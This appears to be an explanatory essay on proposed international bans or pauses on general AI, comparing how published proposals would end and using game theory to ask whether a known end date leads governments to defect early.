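# Do temporary bans on general AI collapse before their end date?

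## How a ban on general AI can come to an end

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that performs at a human level across all cognitive domains. Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as driving a car, while superintelligence would be substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. A ban on general AI is an agreement among states to halt development beyond some limit, and people who mean the halt to be temporary usually call it a pause. No such ban exists, but researchers have drafted several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one out as a full treaty text. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

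Inspectors cannot measure generality directly, so drafters use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could still use existing models and build narrow AI.

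A cap on operations does not by itself stop progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms let developers get more and more out of a run at the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, so they would also restrict some research on algorithms.

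According to Finke, most proposals for a halt envision an end because their advocates expect great benefits from AI that people can build safely. Finke notes that some authors, including Anthony Aguirre, would rather nobody ever developed certain levels of capability. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that a permanent ban needs permanent enforcement, which would be hard to sustain and perhaps dangerous in itself. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay.

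Carlsmith also roughly estimates the harm from delay. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. By this reasoning, the right time to lift a ban depends on how fast safety research is progressing at that point, which nobody can know when signing the ban.

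### Four kinds of ending

A ban with a fixed end date lapses on a calendar date known to all parties unless they renew it. Finke rates fixed end dates high on verifiability because nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. But the date arrives whether or not the danger has passed, so Finke rates them low on accuracy, meaning how well an ending captures whether the parties have dealt with the risk.

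A ban with a scheduled review stays in force until the parties agree to change it. They meet at set intervals, every three years in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A treaty with an expiry date can look similar, since it may also provide for a conference to vote on an extension, but its ban ends if the conference deadlocks.

A conditional ban ends when a stated condition is met. The best-known example is a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until there is a wide consensus among scientists that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Such a condition addresses what people care about, but it is vague. Somebody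 has to decide what counts as consensus, and governments may not want to leave that decision to a council of experts who weigh the risks differently.

Both opponents and supporters of a ban could also manipulate the conditions for ending it. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy a condition's wording, whatever its intent. If the condition were an absence of AI-related accidents, someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause one.

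Withdrawal differs from the other endings because one party leaves while the agreement continues for the rest. Arms-control treaties commonly allow it, after a period of notice, when "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests. A treaty without such a clause can still end or lose members. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs how treaties work, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. If the treaty has no provision on withdrawal, a single party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In narrow cases, a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke suggests that, for a ban on general AI, such a change might be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.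 One withdrawal may also lead to others, since a major power that left in order to race would give the rest a reason to follow.

### What a party can do before the end

If a ban only caps training runs, a government that expects it to end can legally prepare by building data centers, hiring researchers and stockpiling chips. Finke notes that developers who felt sure the agreement would not be renewed could spend the remaining time doing this. The parties might then have to tighten the rules near the end of the ban, when enforcement would be getting harder anyway. How much preparation is legal depends on how the agreement is written. Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities, so a larger hidden stockpile would be a violation.

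Defection means resuming the banned work itself while the ban is in force. A government that defects in secret has to hide either chips or researchers. Large clusters of chips are conspicuous, but research on algorithms is much easier to hide, and a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue an unfamiliar approach to AI without being noticed.

Carlsmith calculates how long a secret program would need to match the capability of a rival that has stopped. He starts from an estimate that better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A program with a tenth of its rival's computing power would need a little over three halvings to catch up (2<sup>3.3</sup> is about 10), which would take a little over two years. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a catch-up time of between just under a year and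 a half and nearly four years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them and experiments would be smaller, though AI that automates research could speed up progress.

A party can also defect openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting up its machines, or it can give notice and leave under the treaty's terms. Monitoring does nothing to prevent either, since both happen in the open. The outcome then depends on how fast the leaver can move and what the others are willing to do about it. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty, which leaves existing chips intact under supervision, may leave little time to respond. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

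All three courses can give a party a head start, meaning a lead when open competition resumes because it began work before the others. In most fields this lead roughly equals the extra time the party spent working. A navy that starts building a battleship a year early has one more battleship for a while, but the ship does not help it design the next one.

AI may be different, because AI models already help with AI research and better ones should help more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of a leading country and a follower, assumes that, with the same chips, research goes ten times as fast with AI that outdoes human scientists in every field as with AI that only automates machine-learning engineering. In the model, getting from the weaker system to the stronger takes 18 months at full speed, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months. So a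 rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway there when the leader finished.

Growth in computing power adds to this. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, whether or not anyone is allowed to train on it, and that research capacity doubles only every year because adding chips has diminishing returns. A country that broke the ban after two years would have sixteen times the computing power and four times the research capacity it had when the ban began, while a compliant rival's best model would be no better than before. The same growth creates the overhang, a burst of sudden progress when a ban ends. Gan chose these growth rates for illustration and does not present them as estimates.

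The practical value of a head start is disputed. In Gan's calibration, a country six months behind owes 81% of its initial progress to knowledge that spreads from the leader. That makes a lead hard to keep, although a secret program would presumably leak less than a public one.

Scher and colleagues call the incentive to defect "illusory" because, if nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. That may be right, but governments act on their own beliefs, and one that trusts its engineers to keep control will still see an incentive to defect. The incentive also depends on the size of the lead. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, so a half-year head start would be nearly as large as the existing gap between the two strongest competitors.

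### Two games

Game theorists use a table of payoffs to describe a choice between restraint and defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties, A and B, each choose without knowing what the other will do. The table below uses the customary numbers, taken from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the ban | B defects |
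|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the ban, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by restraint. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by restraint. Defection is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the ban. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Trust does not help here. If A thinks B will keep the ban with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from restraint and 1 + 4*p* from defection, which is larger for every value of *p*. The game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners.

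The stag hunt has a different structure. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With keeping the ban in place of the stag, the payoffs in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* look like this:

| | B keeps the ban | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. In one equilibrium both keep the ban, and in the other both defect. Which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Keeping the ban is worth 2*p* to A, where *p* is the probability A gives to B keeping it, and defecting is worth 1. A should therefore keep the ban if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Neither gains by defecting if it trusts the other to keep the ban, but the agreement can collapse if one doubts the other.

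Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore makes sense if the rival is rushing, but otherwise it adds 40 percentage points to the risk.

How a country weighs that depends on how much it wants to win. If extinction is worth 0 and a world order on the country's own terms is worth 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and joint restraint is worth 0.9 times the value the country places on a shared order. Restraint is then the better choice if that value is above about 0.56. A government that believes the risk is 5% if it rushes and 1% if nobody does (invented figures, for comparison) would have to value the shared order at 0.96 or more, nearly as highly as outright victory, before it preferred restraint.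 So two governments in the same situation could rank rushing and restraint differently because they estimate the risk differently. Carlsmith also allows for a worse case, in which a government thinks the danger isn't real and would not want a joint halt even if everyone else kept to it.

Both tables describe a single choice, but the parties to a ban choose repeatedly over years, with some knowledge of what the others did last time. Restraint can then be worthwhile even with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because a party that defects today may face a rival that defects tomorrow. This threat weakens as the end approaches, because there is less time left to carry it out. According to a well-known argument that works backwards from the end, a ban with a known end should never hold at all. Evidence from models, experiments and past agreements is needed to settle whether a known end really brings early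 defection, and if so, under what conditions.

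## What published proposals say about lifting a ban

Parties to a ban can race toward its end only if they have some idea when it will end. Researchers and campaigners have published several proposals since 2023, and five of them cover most of the possibilities. A ban could end after a few months, after a decade or two, or once people agree that the danger has passed.

### Proposals that give a length

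In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter to all AI labs. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for "at least 6 months", according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Labs could have kept selling GPT-4 and training weaker systems. The pause would have been voluntary, so a lab that joined could have left at any time without notice. The leading companies did not agree to pause.

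The words "at least" allow for a longer pause, but the signatories put nobody in charge of extending it. A lab would therefore have planned for six months, which it could have spent designing its next model and buying chips, and started training as soon as the pause ended. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A six-month pause today would therefore delay a leading model by about the length of one training run.

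*A Narrow Path*, a far more ambitious plan that Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, proposes that governments adopt measures strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Twenty years is a target for how long the measures should hold. If a treaty made it the expiry date, every party would know two decades in advance when competition would resume.

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause, which governments would enforce by controlling what kinds of AI chips are manufactured. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the authors, told Nautilus that the leading companies would stop training new models for "maybe 10 years". In a Mint op-ed with the economist Barry Eichengreen, he and his co-author Fithian wrote that the pause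 could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Both figures are estimates of how long the pause could hold, not fixed end dates.

### Chips that cannot train new models

Developers can use the same chips to train a model and to run it, which is called inference. An inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training depends on and specialises in the ones that inference needs. People could keep using existing models, which Holliday says these chips would run very efficiently. But nobody could practically train a successor on such chips, however many they had.

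Governments could also require chips that run only models that have met safety standards. In one version, manufacturers build a single approved model into the circuit, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Such chips already exist, but they are not very attractive while new models keep replacing old ones. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make them a better investment.

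Once the pause began, factories would stop making chips that can train AI models. Eichengreen and colleagues think governments could enforce this because the supply chain depends on so few firms. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, and it relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to move one unnoticed. Fithian says China has probably come closest to building the whole supply chain at home but is still a long way off.

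Existing chips are harder to deal with. Fithian proposes that governments find and register the vast majority of them using buyers' and sellers' accounting and tax records. Inspectors would then check that owners had set the chips up to make training difficult. He admits that the tools for these checks are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

Fithian's confidence rests mostly on how large a violation would have to be. Anyone who wanted to move well beyond today's models would have to run a huge number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. He also says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone.

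Governments would phase out the old chips as production of inference-only chips grew. Eichengreen and colleagues say the reason is that the old chips could then not "fuel a renewed AI race". If the phase-out worked, nobody would have the chips to begin a large training run on the day the pause ended. A government that wanted to race would have to restart production first, and its rivals would probably notice. That would lengthen their response window, the time they have to detect a defection and restart before their position is lost.

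How much inference-only chips would lengthen the window depends on how quickly a factory could switch back to making chips that can train models. If the switch took a few months, rivals would get a few months' warning. The protection would be weakest early on, while the old chips were still in use and the tools for checking them were still new.

Better algorithms also threaten the scheme, because they reduce the number of chips that a violator has to hide. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, Astra's 100,000-chip run would take about 410 chips after five years and about two after ten. A violator would want a better model than Astra, though, and one that needed a hundred times as much computation would take about 170 chips after ten years.

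Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause. If the computation needed fell threefold every two years instead of every year, the more ambitious model would still take about 41,000 chips after ten years, rather than about 170. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding 41,000 chips in use for months, but a poor chance of finding 170. The rate of algorithmic progress may therefore determine how long a hardwired pause can last, whatever length the parties agree on.

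Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that, with enough cooperation, governments could set up "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for openly declared work during the pause. A few of these chips would then survive until the end of the pause, in places that all parties could watch.

### Proposals that set a condition

The October 2025 statement names nobody to decide when there is enough scientific consensus and public support to lift the prohibition. The public support condition is the vaguer of the two, since the statement does not specify which country's public has to agree or how to measure that agreement. A government that tightly controls its media could report strong support whenever it wanted to restart.

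The statement covers only superintelligence, so general AI short of that level would stay legal. This may matter more than the statement's vagueness about how the ban would end. Scher and colleagues warn that general AI able to automate AI research could speed up the path to superintelligence, and that this feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Under a ban on superintelligence alone, two rivals could lawfully develop AI to the point where it can automate AI research, then wait. Whoever moved first when the ban ended, or shortly before, would already be close to superintelligence.

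In a version of their paper for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. They set the limit much lower, aiming to stop before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research. Developers could build narrow AI and, with approval, carry out medium-sized training runs. Inspectors would check that these runs used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. A new method in one of these runs would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

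Scher and colleagues intend the treaty to last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous", potentially for decades. They leave the details open but suggest that, before lifting the restrictions, the parties might require a record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) over several years, and an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. The parties might also require strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Governments might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems.

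It is unclear whether anyone could meet these conditions while the ban was in force. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, which the ban would prevent. So a long record of success with weaker systems might not reassure a cautious government.

They also consider the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. They reply that early general AI might not be able to solve the problem quickly, that a more capable system would be more dangerous to build, and that people might not be able to trust or control either system. These are good reasons not to count on a short ban, but they also mean the ban would block some of the best evidence for ending it. Governments would eventually have to lift it without complete evidence or keep it permanently.

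Scher and colleagues think a halt of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that permits a long halt, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is acceptable. A short term with extensions would require every party to agree again just as each was preparing for the halt to end.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues want few members because a small group can change the rules quickly. If the council also decided when to lift the ban, and needed both governments to agree, either could keep the ban in force. A government that was behind in AI might like that arrangement because it could keep the ban until it felt ready to compete.

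### Leaving before the end

The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement were requests, so governments have nothing to withdraw from. A country can leave a treaty, though, and monitoring cannot stop one that leaves openly, so Scher and colleagues rely on pressure instead.

The proposed treaty would use export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment mainly against states outside the agreement, so a country that left would presumably face the same controls, and perhaps sanctions too. If that failed, other countries could take further steps to disrupt its work. Aaron Scher discusses destroying infrastructure as one possible measure in a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

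Such threats might deter a country from leaving, but they would also make it dangerous to give notice, because rivals would have time to cut off the country's chips or do something worse. A government determined to build superintelligence would do better to work in secret and leave only when somebody found out.

Scher and colleagues also foresee that the agreement could fail before any condition for lifting it was met. World leaders might weigh the danger that a secret project would succeed against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their decision would depend mainly on what they thought the other side was doing, and very little on the state of alignment research. Better verification would help by giving them less reason to fear a secret project.

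The hardwired pause, too, depends on verification. Fithian and Holliday consider only the case where the United States and China both want to stop, as long as each can be confident that the other has. If either government lost that confidence, it would no longer have a reason to continue. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might get China interested, but he assumes that both countries take part for the full ten years.

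In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios and forecasts about AI, describes how a pause by one country might end. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the offer was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

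That pause would end with a judgment about China's intentions, and China could influence that judgment. It could keep the talks going while its companies caught up, or end the pause by appearing determined to race. The risk is probably worth taking if the pause is short compared with the American lead. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far longer than that lead, so he wants an international agreement.

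He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he said he believes people can build it safely. Amodei objects to having a pause at all, however it ends.

### Which proposals give rivals a date

The table compares the five proposals on their endings.

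| Proposal | Length or condition | Who decides that it is over | A date to race toward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months | Each lab for itself | Yes, and very close |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | 20 years | The governments that adopt it | Only if a treaty makes the figure an expiry date |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | No |
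| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Probably the United States and China | No |
| Hardwired pause, 2026 | About ten years or more | Probably the United States and China | An approximate one |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is more specific. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

The letter has the clearest end date of the five, but a lab that cheated by starting early could have gained six months at most. The hardwired pause has a less definite end, but it gives governments far more time to prepare for it, and they would not need to know the exact day. If they all expected the pause to last about ten years, each could plan to have its engineers and chip factories ready by the ninth, and would have to assume the others were doing the same.

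Eichengreen and colleagues answer the worry about cheating by pointing out that the parties are in a repeated game, so a cheat may lose more when the agreement breaks down than it first gained. This argument is reasonable for the early years, but a widely expected end at ten years would weaken it for all parties at about the same time.

The proposal acknowledges that governments may lack the patience to keep cooperating, but it doesn't discuss whether the length of the pause might affect that patience. It is therefore safest to read "a decade or more" as a forecast. Governments that adopted the scheme could leave the figure out of the agreement and decide at regular reviews whether to continue the pause.

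Leaving out the end date creates other problems. Under the 2025 statement, any government could pick scientists who agreed with it, announce a scientific consensus, and restart development. Its rivals would call this a violation, and no text or institution could settle the dispute. Each side would know this beforehand, so a government that feared such an announcement might prepare for it as it would have prepared for an end date. But it would have to stay ready all the time.

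The treaty avoids this if the council has to agree, but it could then last far longer than the danger. A government that thinks each year of delay causes deaths, as Carlsmith calculates, would have a serious objection to signing. A government may also be reluctant to join if it cannot see how it would get out. A fixed end date would reassure it, but everyone would then know when to start racing.

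More precise conditions would help only up to a point. Scher and colleagues could specify, for instance, how many years of successful alignment research they want and who would assess it. But researchers and governments could then see how close they were to meeting the condition. If the treaty required a five-year record and four years had passed, the parties would have something very like an end date.

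### The rush afterwards

Critics have written more about what happens once a ban ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper that models how developers should pace their work, mentions two warnings. The AI Futures Project thinks computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast development once the agreement ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists an overhang of computing power among the ways a pause can backfire.

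These warnings apply more to some proposals than to others. A six-month pause leaves little time for chips to pile up. Under the treaty, factories could go on making AI chips, and inspectors would track the new ones, so monitored buildings could hold a very large number of chips when the restrictions ended. The owners would then need only permission to start training. The limits on research would reduce the overhang by slowing the progress of algorithms, but they would not affect the hardware. The hardwired pause would limit the hardware too, because owners would have replaced their old chips with ones that cannot train. This would slow AI down, but that is the stated purpose of the pause.

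Scher and colleagues list the existence of a globally monitored project as a possible condition for lifting the ban. This condition is the best protection against a rush, because the accumulated chips could go to that project. A country that had prepared in secret would then be competing with a single large program backed by the other parties, and a head start of a few months would be worth much less. But they say only that the conditions "may include" such a project, so the parties could drop it and still lift the ban.

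## The argument that a known end date undoes a ban

Suppose two governments ban general AI until a date that both know. Neither can punish the other for starting work on the last day, because the ban will be over the next morning. If both will start on the last day, neither gains anything by holding back the day before, and the same goes for each earlier day. Game theorists call this reasoning from the last period to the first backward induction, and it implies that a ban with a known end date never holds at all.

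### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma ten times, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and add up their points. If both keep the ban in every round, each gets 30.

Nothing follows round 10, so it is the same as a single game, and both players defect. In round 9, both know they will each get 1 point in round 10 whatever they do now, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect ten times and finish with 10 points each.

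The collapse is easier to picture as each party trying to defect one round before the other. Suppose each plans to keep the ban until the other breaks it, and to defect from then on. A can get 32 points instead of 30 by defecting in round 10. If B expects this, it would get 28 points by also waiting until round 10, but 30 by defecting in round 9. Each time a party moves its defection to one round before the other's, it gains 2 points, but only until the other does the same. Once both defect in round 1, each gets 20 points fewer than if both had kept the ban.

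Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) explain in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that in games of this type, constant defection is the only course of play in which neither party can gain by changing its plan. They add that this is true for any finite number of rounds, whether ten or a thousand. If the game has no last round, the parties can sustain cooperation indefinitely.

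The proof assumes that the game is the same in each round, that nothing afterwards depends on how the parties behaved, and that both know which round is the last. It also assumes that their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each party maximizes its own points, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows, and so on without limit. This assumption is needed because each step back from the last round adds a layer of belief. B defects in round 9 because it expects A to defect in round 10, and A defects in round 8 because it expects B to expect that.

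A ban on general AI would fit these assumptions badly. Chips and algorithms would improve while it was in force, so a month's head start might be worth more in the last year than in the first. Everyone knows a fixed end date, but reviews and conditions make it uncertain which round is the last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

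The proof also requires that each party take every gain, however small. Defecting in round 10 brings A 2 points on top of 30, or 0.2 points a round. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, the economist Roy Radner (1980) studied firms that are content to get close to their best possible result. He found that such firms can keep a cartel going for any given length of time if the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms and the industry's life is short, competition returns. By analogy, a ban with two or three members would have a better chance than one with thirty. Scher and colleagues also want few members, but for a different reason.

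The problem with this way out is that the gain looks small only when averaged over the whole game. In round 10 itself, A chooses between 3 points and 5. A government in the last year of a ban would be looking at the year ahead, and if it thought a head start might decide who dominates the next century, it would hardly consider the gain negligible.

### The chain store

The German economist Reinhard Selten gave the classic statement of the puzzle in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), which a journal published in 1978. In his story, a chain store faces potential competitors in one town after another.

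*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) describes a game in which a chain store faces one potential competitor in each of 20 towns. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened earlier. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If it opens a shop and the chain store shares the market, both get 2. If the chain store starts a price war, both get 0.

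In town 20, a price war would leave the chain store 2 points worse off than sharing the market, and there is no later competitor to deter. So the chain store shares the market, and the competitor, expecting this, opens. A price war in town 19 would therefore deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 competitors open and the chain store gets 40 points.

Few people would run the chain store this way. Suppose it fights in the first three towns, the next 14 competitors then stay out, and the last three open because the end is near. The chain store gets 76 points. Selten did not expect well-informed players to follow the theory, and he called this conflict between plausible behavior and game theory the chain store paradox. He also warned readers not to take the story as a model of a real situation.

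The chain store's threat to fight resembles a government's threat to restart if its rival does, but the government's threat is easier to believe, which favors the ban. A price war hurts the chain store, so competitors have reason to doubt that it will fight, whereas a government would want to restart anyway once its rival had.

Rosenthal answers the puzzle by arguing that nobody can be certain what another player will do later. He proposes that players assign probabilities to each other's future moves and then reason backwards. In one of his examples, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or go on, and strict backward induction has the first player stop at once. Rosenthal instead supposes that players choose the better option more reliably when the difference in payoff is larger. At the last move, the player has a 90% probability of stopping. The player before can then expect 8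 from stopping and 7.3 from going on, a smaller difference, so the probability of stopping there falls to 78%. The uncertainty grows as the calculation works backwards, and going on becomes certain before the calculation reaches the first move.

He chose the formula for illustration, and a different one could give a weaker effect. But the example shows how a 10% doubt about the last move can change what is rational at the start. A government might reasonably have such a doubt about a rival whose ministries disagree or whose leader might change before the ban ends.

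### Doubts about the rival

Kreps and colleagues use a more specific doubt. Suppose B thinks there is a small probability, *q*, that A can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying B's previous move. In fact A is an ordinary player who wants as many points as possible. If A defects while B is cooperating, B learns at once that A is an ordinary player, and both defect for the rest of the game. A therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. B does better to cooperate, because A will act like a tit-for-tat player whether or not it is one.

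Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection stays below a limit that depends on *q* but not on the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, by their formula, neither party defects while more than 3 + 6/*q* rounds remain, provided the parties do not settle on an equilibrium that is worse for one of them and better for neither. If *q* is 10%, that threshold is 63 rounds. If each month counts as a round, a 20-year ban would hold for at least its first 177 months.

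The formula allows for defection in the last 63 rounds, which cover the whole of a 24-month ban, so it doesn't guarantee that such a ban would hold at any point. The ban may still hold, because the formula's limits are loose. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, though they would expect it only in the last one.

Cooperation can last even when the only doubt is about what one player knows. Suppose A is an ordinary self-interested player and B knows it, but A isn't sure that B knows. A will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B will pretend to be deceived because it benefits from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues extend this to any number of layers of doubt. Cooperation lasts until near the end as long as A's self-interest never becomes common knowledge. Two governments under a ban could therefore privately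 regard each other as ruthless and still comply for years. A leader who announced that the country would race at the first opportunity would undermine this cooperation.

Kreps and colleagues also consider the possibility that each side might prefer joint restraint, as in a stag hunt. If each side thinks there is a small chance that the other does, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium. Defection throughout is also an equilibrium, so the parties must also expect cooperation from each other. If only one party's preference is uncertain and everyone knows that the other would rather defect, the ban unravels from the start. So a ban would still unravel if the United States were unsure about China's motives but its own wish to race were obvious.

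### A ban that ends in month 24

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out how long a party can work in secret and how much the resulting lead is worth, the two factors that matter most in an AI race. The illustration below includes both, using invented numbers.

In a simple example, two governments agree on a ban that ends in month 24. Each month of restraint is worth 1 to each government, and each month of lead is worth 3 to the government that is ahead. The first to break the ban loses 6, for example through sanctions and lost trust. A government that starts developing general AI in secret has *d* months before its rival notices and starts too.

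Consider a government that starts *k* months early. It gives up *k* months of restraint, since the ban is worth nothing to it once it has broken it. Its lead is *k* months if the ban ends before the rival notices, and *d* months otherwise. Compared with waiting for month 24, it gains

3 · min(*k*, *d*) − *k* − 6.

The table shows the result for three detection times.

| Months early (*k*) | Rival notices after 2 months | Rival notices after 3 months | Rival notices after 6 months |
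|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −6 | −3 | 6 |
| 12 | −12 | −9 | 0 |
| 24 | −24 | −21 | −12 |

If the rival takes *d* months to notice a violation, the best time to start one is *d* months before the ban ends, because starting earlier gives up mutual restraint without adding to the lead. Starting then gains 2*d* − 6. If the rival notices after two months, even the best-timed violation loses 2, so the ban holds until its last day. If the rival takes six months, starting in month 18 gains 6.

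The rival can do the same calculation. If it expects the first government to start in month 18, the ban effectively ends then, and because detection takes six months, the rival does best to start in month 12. The first government can foresee this and start in month 6, and the rival can foresee that and start in month 0. Neither then has a lead, and each has lost 24 months of restraint, worth 24 points, by trying to gain 6 points.

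On the first day, neither government would want to break the ban if it trusted the other to comply until month 24. Starting immediately would lose it 12, because it would give up two years of restraint for a six-month lead. A government gains only by starting between 3 and 12 months early. The known end date creates this temptation to start early, and each government's expectation that the other will act on it brings the temptation forward to the first day.

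The argument applies to a ban of any length. With a six-month detection time, a 20-year ban also unravels, in 40 steps instead of 4. But it seems doubtful that any government would reason through 40 steps about what its rival expects it to expect. A government that took only the first step would start six months before the end, and one that took two would start a year before. For a long ban, a rush in the last year or two is therefore more believable than a collapse at the outset.

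### What moves the threshold

In this illustration, the ban holds if the rival notices a breach within three months. That threshold is the loss from breaking the ban first, divided by how much more a month of lead is worth than a month of restraint: 6 / (3 − 1) = 3. Doubling the loss to 12 would raise the threshold to six months, and so would reducing the value of a month's lead from 3 to 2. If a month of lead were worth no more than a month of restraint, neither side would ever gain by starting early.

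Detection time and the value of a lead are linked, because a small secret program would be harder to detect but also slower. A handful of researchers working on algorithms might stay hidden for all 24 months, and if they progressed at full speed, starting on the first day would gain 42. At a quarter of full speed, each hidden month would be worth only 0.75, less than the month of restraint given up, so the program wouldn't be worth starting. The dangerous case is a program that is both fast and hard to detect.

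Economists have studied a similar problem in firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. Two firms might both prefer to wait, but each could profit by going first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) finds that the fear of the other going first leaves the leader no better off than the follower. It also finds that joint late adoption is an equilibrium if the gain from going first is small enough. This corresponds to the three-month threshold, below which both governments can wait for month 24. With more than two firms, leaders and followers need not profit equally, so a ban among several states might unravel differently from one between two.

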